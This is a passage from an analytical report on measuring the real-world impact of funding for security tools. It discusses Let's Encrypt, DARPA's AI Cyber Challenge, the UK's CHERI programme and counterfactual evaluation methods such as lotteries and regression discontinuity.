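A tool can also reach the public before its long-term use is secure. Sudo lets a user run commands with an administrator's powers, and its original version has a long history of memory errors. ISRG's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes a safer replacement, sudo-rs, which the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a non-profit, began planning with partners in 2022. In 2025 sudo-rs became part of Ubuntu 25.10, a version of the Linux operating system supported only until July 2026. ISRG hoped that Ubuntu's long-term version would adopt it next, and expected millions of people to benefit if it did. An evaluator who stopped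 at the 2025 release would have recorded a success without knowing whether the tool would reach most of those people.

### From a flaw found to a repair installed

Tools that look for flaws need a separate count of the repairs that reach affected computers, because even a heavily used tool protects nobody until those repairs are installed. The figures below are invented.

| Step | Flaws left | Why some drop out |
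|---|---|---|
| Found: the tool reports a possible flaw | 1,000 | |
| Confirmed: a person or a test shows that it is real | 500 | Some reports are false alarms or duplicates |
| Repaired: the maintainers accept a correction | 300 | Maintainers lack time, or the correction breaks something else |
| Released: a version containing the correction is available to users | 240 | Corrections wait for the next version, and older versions may never get them |
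| Installed: affected systems run the corrected version | Equivalent to 120 | Only half the systems, on average, have updated |

A grantee could truthfully announce that its tool had found 1,000 possible flaws, even though the protection is equivalent to completely repairing 120. The last row gives an equivalent number because each of the 240 corrections has been installed on some systems but not others. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge rewarded systems for finding and repairing flaws, which come before installation.

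Some funders already hold records that could help count repaired flaws. According to its *Bug Resilience Program FAQ*, the Sovereign Tech Fund, the German government's fund for open-source software, pays one bounty for each properly disclosed report of a flaw and another to the project when it repairs the flaw. An evaluator could compare the two sets of payments to work out what share of the reported flaws the projects had repaired.

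A funded repair may sit unused in the project's files. *Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) compared twelve code repositories, from four projects supported by one fund, with 62 similar repositories that the fund had not supported. The funded repositories accepted about 175 per cent more changes than expected without the money. The study found no significant effect on the number of releases, and the estimate was negative.

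The projects may have put more changes into each release, which would not harm users. The study is small, its estimates are very uncertain, and Domenech Burin works for the agency that runs the fund. Still, the result is a good reason to count accepted changes and releases separately.

Fixes take longest to install when they reach users through other companies. One of the four projects was curl, a tool for transferring data that also runs inside cars, televisions, routers and medical devices. Domenech Burin cites a figure of more than 20 billion installations. When curl's maintainers release a fix, each manufacturer has to add it to its own product and get it to the owners, and some older devices will never receive it. Meanwhile, attackers can study the fix to learn where the flaw was.

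Strictly speaking, the invented tool's coverage should therefore be a share of systems, and the list of 1,000 projects is a stand-in for those systems. If only half the systems that rely on the 40 protected projects run corrected versions, coverage is closer to 2 per cent than 4.

### Let's Encrypt and the encrypted web

Let's Encrypt is a rare example of a free security service whose effect on adoption outsiders can follow closely. It is run by ISRG, supported by donors, and gives websites the certificates they need for HTTPS, which encrypts web connections. Browsers use these certificates to check that they have reached the real site. Before Let's Encrypt, getting a certificate was often expensive and usually required a complicated manual process, according to Let's Encrypt's *Ten Years as a Free, Open, and Automated Certificate Authority* (2025). The service issued its first publicly trusted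 certificate on 14 September 2015.

ISRG reports that it has issued more than seven billion certificates and that the number of websites it served rose from 492 million to 762 million in a year. The certificate total is much larger because each certificate lasts 90 days and site owners have to keep replacing it. If they renew after about 60 days, as ISRG advises, one website accounts for six certificates a year. ISRG plans to cut the standard lifetime to 45 days by February 2028, which will roughly double the number of certificates issued even if the number of users stays the same.

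Let's Encrypt's *10 years* (2025) calls the number of certificates "only an indirect measure of value" and favours the share of web users' connections made over HTTPS. Browser makers collect this figure, which they can calculate because they see both encrypted and unencrypted connections. A certificate provider cannot inflate it by issuing more certificates. The measure also gives more weight to the sites people visit most.

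According to Willison's (2025) reading of Let's Encrypt's statistics, the worldwide share of Firefox traffic using HTTPS rose from 39 per cent at the start of 2016 to about 80 per cent in December 2025. Most of the increase happened in the first five years or so, and the share has hardly changed since. In the United States it is close to 95 per cent.

*10 years* gives a starting figure of below 30 per cent, which probably dates from before Let's Encrypt had issued many certificates. Measuring from that figure could therefore credit the service with growth that was already under way.

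Google's figures for Chrome are higher. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30 to 45 per cent of page loads used HTTPS in 2015 and 95 to 99 per cent around 2020, after which the share levelled off. The two browsers have different users, and the figures also depend on which pages the browser maker includes. On Linux computers, 84 per cent of Chrome's page loads used HTTPS, but the share was nearly 97 per cent after Thompson and colleagues excluded private sites such as company intranets and home routers. Public sites are probably the better denominator for Let's Encrypt, since the owner of a private site often cannot easily get a certificate that browsers trust.

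W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Let's Encrypt for websites* (2026) found Let's Encrypt certificates on 60.7 per cent of all websites on 11 January 2026. The number of sites Let's Encrypt served had recently grown by more than half in a year, while the share of encrypted traffic in Firefox stayed about the same. Many of the new sites may have few visitors, or may have already offered encryption through another provider.

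These are excellent data on adoption, but they do not show how many attacks Let's Encrypt prevented. HTTPS stops someone on the same network from reading or altering a page on its way to the visitor. It does not protect people who visit a criminal's own site, which can also have a valid certificate. Browser records of encrypted connections cannot show which ones someone would otherwise have attacked.

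A high share of HTTPS page loads may also overstate the protection. Thompson and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one unencrypted page load to send someone to a harmful page, and that attackers have done this. If 98 per cent of page loads use HTTPS, a person who opens 100 pages a day still gives an attacker two chances a day. For that reason, Google planned to make Chrome ask permission before opening an unencrypted public site, starting with the version due in October 2026.

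The browser figures also include sites with certificates from other providers, and some of those sites would have adopted HTTPS anyway. ISRG acknowledges that it "can't claim all the credit".

### What three security funders publish

The Open Technology Fund, which helps people get around censorship and surveillance, publishes the largest figures for use. Its *Annual Report FY2022* (2024) reports that 2 billion people a day use technology the fund has supported, and that two-thirds of mobile phone users have technology it helped to develop. USAGM (2024), the US government agency that funds it, repeated much the same figures in a summary from late 2024. The daily figure measures active use, and the share of phone users measures installation.

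The totals are so large that they probably include people whose apps contain a component the fund once supported. These people benefit from the component, but the totals don't show how much of it the fund paid for or whether its makers would have built it without the money.

The fund's figure for its anti-censorship tools is much closer to measuring use by the people most exposed. In April 2024, Open Technology Fund (2024) announced support for tools such as Psiphon and Lantern, with the goal of giving up to 46 million people a month access to the open internet in countries including China, Iran and Russia. By the end of the year, USAGM was reporting the same number as a result, saying the fund's tools regularly served "as many as 46 million monthly users". Because that number is a maximum, an evaluator would need the typical number of users, and the number of people facing censorship in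 each country, to calculate coverage.

The Sovereign Tech Agency, which runs the German fund, mostly measures activity inside the projects it pays for. Its first evaluation, *Evaluation Report Pilot Phase* (Sovereign Tech Fund, 2023), relied on interviews with six of the nine projects. Domenech Burin's later study counts code changes, reported problems, contributors and releases, and uses downloads and dependents only to find comparable projects. *I'm delighted to rejoin the Sovereign Tech Fellowship*, by the Python developer and agency fellow hugovk, lists 6,642 contributions and 901 proposed code changes under the heading "Arbitrary statistics".

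In Sharratt's *Measuring the impact of our funding*, the agency admits to "a significant gap" in measuring what public money does for open-source software. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024), by Sharratt and his co-authors, proposes combining counts of code changes with accounts of how the people in each project are faring. The two are hard to separate because paying some contributors may change how much work the volunteers are willing to do.

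Alpha-Omega mainly reports money spent and work done. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) says that Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft funded its work in 2024, when it made nearly $4.5 million in grants and helped to staff security teams at ten organisations. OpenSSF, an associated open-source security foundation, credits it with $5.8 million for 14 projects in 2025 and more than 60 security audits and similar engagements. The Linux Foundation says that Alpha-Omega has a record of "turning money into security", but these figures measure only the money and the work it paid for.

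The share of users whose version contains the funded improvement is a better measure than the number of users, because Alpha-Omega and the German agency often fund software that is already widely used. The Linux kernel and curl had enormous numbers of users before the grants and would have kept them without the grants. An evaluator can already estimate this share for Python packages, because PyPI's logs record the version of each package downloaded. If 70 per cent of recent downloads are of a version that includes the repair, the other 30 per cent still contain the flaw.

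## What became of two funded programmes, the AI Cyber Challenge and Digital Security by Design

The AI Cyber Challenge and the UK's Digital Security by Design programme both delivered most of what their funders paid for. DARPA got seven working systems that find and repair software flaws, and the UK government got a working prototype of a more secure computer chip. There is much less evidence that people outside the programmes use these technologies. Both programmes left unusually detailed records, so an evaluator can see roughly how far each one got towards making the public safer.

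### The contest and its planted flaws

In DARPA's earlier contest for automatic flaw-finding, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, systems worked on simplified programs for an artificial type of computer. For the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, DARPA wanted systems that could handle the open-source software that real infrastructure depends on. It required the finalists to publish their code and offered them support in commercialising it, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the winning team.

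Forty-two teams entered the AI Cyber Challenge. Seven reached the final, and each received $2 million to improve its system over the next year, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second. These awards and the three top prizes total $22.5 million. *Hack to the Future* (Woeste) puts the whole prize pot at $30.5 million.

The AI Cyber Challenge final lasted about 143 hours, and the systems ran without human help. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the organisers copied 24 open-source projects and planted 63 flaws in the copies, most of them written by hand so that AI models would not have seen them in training. In some tasks, a system had to search a whole project, and in others only a recent change to it. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models.

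The organisers awarded points according to how much work a result would save a maintainer. An input that proved a flaw was real earned up to 2 points, and a correct repair earned up to 6. Teams could earn up to 7 more by correctly linking the proof, the repair and any related report, or lose up to 7 by linking them wrongly. Late answers earned as little as half the points of immediate ones, and inaccurate teams lost part of their score.

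DARPA reports that the finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. It originally counted 70 planted flaws, so early coverage such as CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* gave success rates of 77 and 61 per cent. The rates later rose to 86 and 68 per cent only because DARPA corrected the total. The 68 per cent is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA describes it as a share of those that teams identified. Teams repaired 80 per cent of the flaws they identified (43 of 54).

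The 54 flaws are those that at least one of the seven systems found, so anyone who downloads a single system should expect it to find fewer. DARPA reports an average cost of $152 per successful task, where a task can be a proof, a repair, a verdict on someone else's report or a correct set of links. According to the AIxCC organisers' slides, total spending on computing and AI models was $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that any team repaired. That figure probably overstates what one user would pay, because seven teams were searching the same code. Neither figure includes the $14 million that the finalists received to improve their systems.

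Zhang and colleagues, some of whom competed in the contest or helped to organise it, ran their own tests of how hard the planted flaws were to find. Fuzzing, an established technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks, found 34 of the 63 without any AI. Together, the finalists' systems found a further 22 that fuzzing had missed.

The repairs were less dependable. When Zhang and colleagues ran two general-purpose repair agents on the planted flaws, experts rejected 38 per cent of one agent's repairs and 46 per cent of the other's, even though all had passed every automatic check. Some of the rejected repairs hid the crash but left the flaw in place, and one made an image program produce the wrong colours at the edges. The two top-placed finalists did better, but 16 to 21 per cent of the repairs they submitted were wrong. Maintainers therefore have to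 read every repair before accepting it, which takes up some of the time the tool was meant to save.

The AI Cyber Challenge's final ranking is a poor guide to which system finds flaws best, because crashes caused most of the gap in scores. One task produced about a terabyte of files, which probably explains why the systems in second and third place scored little afterwards. Another team's system generated good repairs but failed to submit most of them. The organisers designed their logs for monitoring and scoring, so in many cases nobody can tell whether a system could not find a flaw or had stopped working.

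### Twenty-seven flaws that nobody planted

The systems also found real flaws in the projects. DARPA announced 18 when it named the winners, Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, and Woeste counts 27. The totals probably differ because people kept checking and merging reports for months after the final.

Woeste works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which OpenSSF asked to handle the reports. The fund brought in Ada Logics, a firm that specialises in this kind of testing. The firm's engineers reproduced all 27 flaws before contacting the maintainers, who receive many worthless AI-written reports.

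Even so, some of the 27 needed no repair. Maintainers had changed the faulty code in several cases between the contest and the retest. Others did not count as security problems under the project's own rules. Apache POI, for example, tells users to expect any type of error when they process a document, so its maintainers do not treat an unexpected error as a flaw. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free testing service for open-source projects, had already found another of the 27, but the project had not yet fixed it.

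Woeste suspects that the contest caused some of the early repairs. The teams had given some projects their fuzzing harnesses, the small programs that connect a fuzzer to the software under test, and these found the same flaws again before Ada Logics had finished checking. A reviewer who saw only that a flaw was already fixed when it was reported would not credit the contest.

Woeste does not say how many of the 27 led to a repair. Maintainers do not want to fix every reproducible flaw, so an evaluator who assumes they do will overstate the benefit. Woeste suggests that future systems read a project's documentation before reporting anything to it.

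### What the $1.4 million bought

In August 2025, DARPA and its partner agency announced an extra $1.4 million, which CyberScoop described as a reward for teams that could show their technology in use in critical infrastructure. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* mentions hospital systems. DARPA's wording was looser, since a great deal of open-source code counts as software "relevant" to critical infrastructure.

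According to Cybersecurity Dive, the teams proposed important open-source packages to examine, and DARPA tracked how they dealt with the maintainers. DARPA capped the rewards at $200,000 for each team and $10,000 for each project. By the time the scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite. DARPA had awarded $830,000, or 59 per cent of the money available.

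This comes to exactly $10,000 per flaw, which seems inconsistent with the cap. If the limit applied to each project, teams would have earned little more than $300,000 from the thirty or so projects. It may have applied to each team, so several could earn money from the same project. An evaluator would want to see the list of payments, because paying per project gives teams a reason to work with many maintainers, whereas paying per flaw gives them a reason to stay with one badly written project.

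In either case, DARPA was mostly paying teams to run their own systems on other people's software. This may have made that software safer, but it was not adoption of the teams' systems.

Progress with the companies that run infrastructure has been slow. Theori, which came third and now sells its system under the name Xint, had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher there, told Cybersecurity Dive that some operators do not understand how the tools would work on their equipment, some think their human staff are enough, and some are interested but cannot get permission.

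Cybersecurity Dive calls Trail of Bits' work on medical devices for the US health department the biggest success so far, and the firm says it has fixed many flaws with the help of healthcare providers and their suppliers. It had to build an entirely new system because the software inside medical devices usually comes as machine code, whereas the contest systems worked on readable source code. Patients may therefore be benefiting from what the team learned in the contest rather than from the tool it entered.

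### Why strangers could not run the systems

DARPA released the code as promised, and AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* links to all seven systems. In March 2026, more than half a year after the final, Chin, Kim and colleagues reported in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were still "largely unusable outside their original teams". They had read the code of all seven and blamed what they call cloud lock-in, infrastructure duplication and monolithic design.

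Cloud lock-in is the most immediate obstacle. The teams built their systems for a particular set-up on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and the organisers shut that set-up down after the final. Team Atlanta's winning system, Atlantis, needs more than 20 Azure machines and 42 tebibytes of storage, and sends commands to Azure as it runs. Its code is public, but nobody can use the published version on a new project without that set-up.

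All seven teams wrote their own versions of the same supporting software. For example, each system has to track its spending on AI models, because a single run without a limit can cost more than $1,000 an hour. It also has to rebuild and retest a program after each attempted repair. When an AI company or cloud provider changes its service, each team has to make the same updates separately. If a team has moved on to other work, its system will probably stop working.

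Monolithic design means that each team built its system as one piece. If one system is better at finding flaws and another is better at repairing them, a user cannot combine those parts without rewriting one of them. The contest scores are of little help, because the organisers scored whole systems and nobody knows how much each component contributed.

Chin and colleagues wrote a framework, OSS-CRS, to remove all three barriers. It runs the systems on the user's own computers, limits spending, and lets the systems share results. It uses the same project format as OSS-Fuzz, so in principle it can work on more than 1,000 open-source projects without special preparation. After moving Atlantis, the winning team's system, to the framework, Chin and colleagues found ten previously unknown flaws in eight projects, three of them serious, so the team's methods evidently work outside the contest.

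Most of the paper's authors work at Georgia Tech, which was part of Team Atlanta, and the paper presents a replacement for the systems it criticises. "Largely unusable" also slightly overstates the problem, because the paper's own comparison shows that three teams had published versions that run on a single machine and a fourth had published instructions for running its system locally.

Running a system locally can still be expensive. Zhang and colleagues note that teams in the final had hundreds of dollars to spend on each task, while many open-source maintainers need something that runs on one machine for very little. The organisers gave every team generous resources so that budgets would not limit what they could try. This was sensible for a research contest, but it rewarded systems that small projects could not afford to run. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests add a track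 with tight resource limits and plan deployment with open-source communities from the start.

OpenSSF has taken on some of this work and now hosts OSS-CRS and the system from the team All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain (FuzzingBrain). In OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), OpenSSF project manager Jeff Diecks describes regular meetings where former rivals compare results and discuss how to approach maintainers. Some projects thought it too aggressive for a team to introduce itself by submitting an AI-written patch. The group concluded that it would be more polite to report the flaw first, explain how the team had found it and attach the patch as a suggestion.

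### What the teams have found since

Some teams have kept running their systems on real software. Woeste's counts are the most useful because, for two teams, she separates the flaws found from those confirmed and fixed.

| Team | Found | Confirmed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62, in 26 projects | 43 (69 per cent) | 36 (58 per cent) |
| Team Atlanta | 25, in 16 projects | 17 (68 per cent) | 9 (36 per cent) |

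The two teams have almost the same confirmation rate, but FuzzingBrain has had 84 per cent of its confirmed flaws fixed (36 ÷ 43), compared with 53 per cent for Team Atlanta (9 ÷ 17). Many of Team Atlanta's reports may be newer, since Chin and colleagues described ten flaws in March 2026 and Woeste later gave a total of 25. Maintainers had agreed with Team Atlanta's other eight confirmed reports and were working on repairs.

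Outsiders cannot tell which of the unconfirmed reports, 19 from FuzzingBrain and 8 from Team Atlanta, are false alarms and which nobody has read yet. The confirmation rates are therefore minimums and could rise as more of these reports are read.

These figures are better than FuzzingBrain's contest results would suggest. The system came fourth, and only 23 per cent of the repairs it submitted in the final were correct, mainly because it sent bursts of bad repairs for one or two tasks. Outside the contest, the team has time to check its results before sending them. Diecks says the maintainers of CUPS, a widely used printing system, very much appreciated the team's flaw reports and repairs, and its help in extending the project's tests.

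A third finalist, 42-b3yond-6ug, has found 12 flaws in the Linux kernel and related components and 10 elsewhere. Woeste does not say how many of these flaws maintainers have confirmed or fixed, or how many of the 83 found under DARPA's prize scheme. Some of the flaws that teams reported to Woeste are probably among the 83, so adding the totals together would count them twice.

"Fixed" here means that the project has accepted a repair, which must still reach the computers that need it. At the award ceremony, Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, said that health care takes an average of 491 days to repair a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in most other industries. At that pace, hospitals would take until December 2026 to repair a flaw disclosed in August 2025.

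### Digital Security by Design and its targets

The UK programme tried to remove a common kind of software flaw by changing the chip. In an ordinary computer, programs find their data with pointers, which are numbers that give a location in memory. An attacker who exploits a faulty pointer may reach data that the program should never touch. CHERI replaces pointers with "capabilities", which also record which part of memory the program may use, and the chip blocks any access outside that part.

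Researchers at Cambridge had worked on the idea for about ten years, but companies had little reason to take it up. Hardware makers would not build a chip without software for it, and developers would not write software for a chip that did not exist. Customers were not asking for one because few understood the risk. The government hoped to solve this by paying for the chip, some of the software and a set of demonstrations at the same time. Its largest award, £37.5 million, went to a project led by the chip designer Arm to build a prototype circuit board called Morello.

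UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), which the consulting firm RSM wrote, compares the programme's results with the targets it had set.

| Measure | Target | Result by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Postgraduate degrees | 30 | 54 |
| New jobs | 100 by 2025 | 405 |
| Private co-investment | £117 million by 2025 | Over £238 million |
| Money from other parts of government | £6 million | £30 million |
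| Industry demonstration projects | 5 | 6 |
| Companies giving the Morello board a positive evaluation | 200 | Not reached |
| Private investment in research and development | £800 million by 2027 | Not yet due |

RSM concluded that the programme succeeded against its original objectives for activities and outputs, which seems fair, but some of the successes are less clear than they look. The degree target covered PhDs and MPhils, which are research degrees, while the result covers PhDs and master's degrees, and the latter may include shorter courses. RSM does not say how many of the 54 degrees would have counted under the original definition.

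The co-investment figure is also generous because it includes nearly £132 million of "aligned" investment, which companies such as Google and Microsoft spent on related work outside the funded projects. Without it, the total would be about £106 million, a little below the target. RSM takes the aligned investment as a sign of confidence in CHERI, and it may well be, but large companies have their own reasons to invest in security, and some might have spent the money without the programme.

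Most of the targets that Digital Security by Design beat measured activity or money. It missed the target that came closest to measuring demand, which was for 200 companies to try the Morello board and like it. Eighty per cent of survey respondents were positive about the board, so the programme probably missed the target because too few companies had tried it.

The programme also produced more than 31 pieces of software, 209 publications and three prototype boards. When RSM finished its work in July 2025, nobody could buy a product based on any of them. RSM therefore reported that the programme's effect on cyber attacks was "yet to be realised".

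### The route through Arm

Under the original plan, Arm would include CHERI in one of its reference designs, which other companies use as a basis for their own chips. The main mobile operating systems could then use it, and CHERI would spread to a huge number of devices as people replaced their phones. RSM now considers this unlikely in the medium term.

The technology worked. The team built the Morello board and verified its design mathematically. The obstacle was the amount of existing software that would need adapting, which RSM describes as prohibitive. RSM believes nobody will adapt it unless a major supplier of phones or software demands it.

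RSM also says that adopting CHERI requires minimal changes to code. Both statements can be true, because small changes to each program add up to a very large job across an entire phone system and all its apps. An evaluator who looked only at a demonstration project might conclude that adoption would be easy.

The programme had paid for a chip and some software but had not found a customer big enough to get everyone else to act, so it met the same deadlock it was set up to break. The Government Accountability Office found that demand from the military or business was among the most important factors in the success of DARPA projects, and this case fits that finding well. In RSM's last round of interviews, the outside influence people mentioned most often was government, through regulation, standards or policy, and several thought it should require secure designs when it buys equipment.

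A second route opened partly by luck when Microsoft announced in September 2022 that it had adapted CHERI to a microcontroller, a small, cheap processor used in things such as industrial controls and household devices. The design used RISC-V, an open chip standard that does not depend on Arm. RSM lists this work among the outside influences on the programme but also says that Microsoft led the work through its involvement in the programme, so it is unclear who deserves the credit.

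In August 2023 the programme's managers responded well by paying lowRISC, which develops open chip designs, to build test boards based on the new approach. They gave the boards to the last group of companies in their trial scheme. RSM credits this work with prompting the first announcements of commercial CHERI products. Small devices also run much less software than phones, so there is less to adapt.

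By July 2025, three companies had announced CHERI processors. Codasip had announced the first commercial version in October 2023, but customers still could not buy it nearly two years later. SCI Semiconductor and Secqai expected to offer products soon, and RSM thought the first might go on sale between the end of 2025 and the beginning of 2026. Those dates have now passed, so a follow-up could start by asking the three companies what they have sold and to whom. This would cost very little compared with the £70 million programme and would provide sales figures in place of a forecast.

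### What each evaluator could observe

The contest organisers had planted the flaws, so they could score every system's output against known answers, which almost no other evaluator of a security tool can do. These scores could not show how the systems would perform on flaws that nobody had planted, or whether anyone would want to use them. The organisers later measured performance on real flaws, but nobody seems to have systematically measured whether people want to use the systems. The published accounts count flaws found, confirmed and fixed, but none gives the number of maintainers who run one of the systems themselves.

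UKRI hired RSM in 2020, near the start of the programme, so RSM could record a baseline and return for interim reviews. It could count degrees, jobs, investment and prototypes, and see that the route through Arm had closed.

RSM's evaluation relied heavily on people with a stake in the programme. Of the 25 people interviewed for the final report, 21 had received awards and only two were external experts. The evaluation also had no comparison group. RSM and UKRI agreed early on that one was not feasible, because there were few projects and the rejected applicants were unlikely to develop a similar chip. RSM instead used contribution analysis, which sets out the steps by which a programme is supposed to achieve its aims and collects evidence on whether each step happened. This method can show where a programme has stalled, as it did here, but it cannot show how much would have happened without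 the programme.

Neither programme had a measured effect on attacks, because very few outsiders were using the DARPA teams' working tools and the UK had a proven chip design but no products. Packaging the DARPA tools to run on an ordinary computer is a job for a few engineers, whereas a new chip needs manufacturers, customers and adapted software, which can take many years. An evaluator who gave both programmes the same rating for adoption would miss this difference, and would probably be too harsh on the chip programme if the review came early.

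DARPA spent little on closing its smaller gap between funded tools and real-world use. It set aside $1.4 million for this, equal to less than 5 per cent of the prize pot, and did not award all of it. OSS-CRS, which addresses the barriers to use, appeared seven months after the final. A funder could reasonably have paid for something like it before the contest ended.

RSM reports that the funded projects showed CHERI can mitigate 70 per cent of known memory safety flaws, and that such flaws make up around 70 per cent of all reported flaws. If both figures are right, CHERI could eventually deal with about half of reported flaws on the devices that use it (0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49). The two figures are suspiciously similar, and one may be a garbled version of the other, so an evaluator should check them against the original experiments before relying on the result. In July 2025 no product on the market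 used CHERI, so it was not yet reducing risk in commercial devices.

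## Estimating what would have happened without the grant

RSM had no comparison group for the UK chip programme, so it counted 405 new jobs but could not tell how many the programme had caused. Nobody can observe the same team both with and without a grant, so evaluators usually estimate the counterfactual from the results of similar teams that were not funded.

Suppose 50 per cent of a funder's grantees end up with a tool in use, and evidence from comparable teams suggests that 30 per cent would have done so without the grant. The grants then account for 20 of the 50 percentage points, so additionality is 40 per cent.

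Additionality = (result with the grant − result without it) ÷ result with the grant

Evaluators can measure what happened with the grant mostly by counting, but they have to estimate what would have happened without it. That estimate can only be as good as the comparison it is based on.

### Drawing lots

The fairest comparison comes from awarding some grants by lottery. This suits grant programmes because reviewers often cannot tell the middling applicants apart. Imagine that 60 teams ask a foundation for money to build defensive tools. The reviewers agree that 10 are outstanding and 20 are weak, but they cannot rank the other 30. The foundation funds the best 10 and draws lots among the 30 for another 15 grants. Since chance alone decided which of the 30 got grants, the 15 losers show roughly what the 15 winners would have done without the money.

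Two years later, nine of the winners and five of the losers have a tool in use. The grants therefore seem to have added four tools, which makes additionality 4 ÷ 9, or 44 per cent. The gap between the groups is 27 percentage points, but with groups this small, chance could shift it a lot, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 60 points. To measure it to within 10 points either way, the foundation would need almost 180 teams in each group, which would mean pooling many rounds or working with other funders.

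Comparing lottery winners with losers also works only if one team's grant doesn't affect another team's prospects, which may not be true when the tools are free. A losing team may give up because a winner has published a tool that does the same job, which makes the grants look more effective than they were. They look less effective than they were if the losing team instead builds on the winner's code and does better than it would have alone. The evaluator also has to work as hard to follow up with the losers as with the winners, since losing teams have no reason to send updates. Finally, the lottery can't show how much the grants helped the 10 outstanding teams, which may have been able to get money elsewhere.

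Funders seldom agree to any of this. The economist Sabrina Howell writes in her NBER research summary, *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, that programme administrators are "typically loath to run experiments".

### Just above and just below the line

If a funder will not award grants by lottery, its ranking of applicants can be almost as useful to an evaluator. Many programmes rank applicants and fund them from the top until the money runs out. The last team to get a grant and the first team to miss out may be nearly equal, so any large difference in what they do next probably comes from the money. In this method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, the evaluator plots later results against rank and looks for a jump at the cut-off. Better-ranked teams should do a little better anyway, so only the jump counts as the effect of the grant.

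Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, used this method to study the US Energy Department's grants to small firms. The grants are part of the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, under which 11 federal agencies reserve part of their research budgets for small businesses. In the period she studied, a firm could win up to $150,000 in Phase 1 to test an idea, and Phase 1 winners could then apply for up to $1 million in Phase 2.

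The programme suited the method because the officials who ranked the firms did not know where the cut-off would fall. A separate office decided how many to fund. On average, 11 firms entered each Phase 1 competition and fewer than two won.

Howell found that an early award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier version of the paper, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), reports a rise from 10 to 19 per cent. Of every 100 winners, about 19 would raise venture capital, but about ten of those would have raised it without the grant. The grants therefore account for only about nine of the 19, an additionality of 47 per cent.

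In *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, a report for the department, Howell (2019) used data on more than 4,500 firms that applied for grants between 1995 and 2013. A Phase 1 award left a firm with about 19 per cent more employees and 15 per cent more revenue than it would otherwise have had. It also raised the firm's patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, by about 250 per cent. These are large effects for a $150,000 award. The study is unusually strong, but Howell could not see how firms spent the money or which patents came from the funded work, and she had no data on whether anyone deployed the technology.

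A cut-off comparison fails if someone can move a favoured applicant above the cut-off, because winners and losers would then differ in more than whether they received money. It can also mislead if winning brings something besides money, such as a government endorsement that impresses investors. Howell thinks the endorsement probably does not explain her results. Santoleri et al. tested this directly using a European scheme for small firms, in which some applicants received a quality label but no funding, and their performance did not improve.

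The method also measures the effect only on firms near the funding cutoff. In Howell's data, the gain in patents shrank by about 20 per cent for each award a firm had already won, which suggests that the effect can vary considerably between applicants. Seven companies had applied more than 50 times each. A funder that keeps backing the same successful teams may be getting much less for its money than the average effect suggests.

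Phase 2 had much weaker effects. Too few firms competed for each Phase 2 award to use the cut-off, so Howell compared winners with losers in her 2019 report. That comparison should overstate the grants' effects, yet she found no significant effect on jobs, payroll, revenue or wages. She found an increase in patents, but it was smaller per dollar than in Phase 1 and lost significance when she included firms that had won before. The weak results may partly reflect who applied. According to her summary for NBER, almost 40 per cent of Phase 1 winners did not try for Phase 2, and those with venture capital were especially likely not to. Firms more than half owned by investors could not apply, and neither could firms that had changed their business strategy. A funder with similar rules could exclude the teams best placed to get a defensive tool into use.

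### Open calls at the Air Force

Many funders of defensive technology must choose whether to specify the tool they want or let applicants propose one. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) studied this choice at the US Air Force, which usually ran SBIR competitions on narrow topics, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which a firm could propose anything it thought the Air Force would need. The two kinds ran side by side, and the study compared firms close to the cut-off for an award in each.

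Winning an open award made the military more likely to adopt a firm's technology. It also raised the firm's chance of getting venture capital and increased its patenting. Winning a conventional award had no measurable effect on any of these, including from 2003 to 2017, before open competitions existed. Conventional awards did create more "lock-in", in which the programme keeps funding the same firms.

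Open competitions attracted younger firms with less history of defence contracts, which explains part of the difference. Openness itself also seems to have helped, because open awards did more for firms that had entered both kinds of competition, and conventional awards did more when their topics were broader.

The result is in tension with GAO's finding that military demand was among the most important factors in whether DARPA's projects made the transition. The Air Force had asked for everything on its conventional list, yet winning made no difference. Perhaps the person who writes a topic often isn't the one who will use the technology, which would make a written request poor evidence of demand.

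Of the business grant studies covered here, this one comes closest to measuring adoption. But the military's willingness to adopt a technology does not show that the technology protected anyone.

### Firms that look alike on paper

An evaluator without rankings can compare grantees with firms of similar age, size, location and industry. This assumes that the records cover everything that affects both who wins a grant and who succeeds. They seldom do, because a database can't list whether a firm has a good idea or a persistent founder.

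The largest recent example is the *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026) from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. It compares 5,919 firms that won Pentagon small-business awards between 2012 and 2020 with 34,351 other research contractors that had no such award.

| Outcome | Award winners | Other contractors | Gap | Gap after adjusting for firms' characteristics |
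|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised private investment | 18 per cent | 6 per cent | 12 points | 9 points |
| Held at least one patent | 34 per cent | 7 per cent | 27 points | about 23 points |

The adjustment removed only a quarter of the gap in investment and about a seventh of the gap in patents. The awards could have caused most of the remaining gaps, but the Pentagon could equally be picking promising firms for reasons missing from the databases. The committee says it cannot tell which, and that the figures do not prove that the awards caused the gaps.

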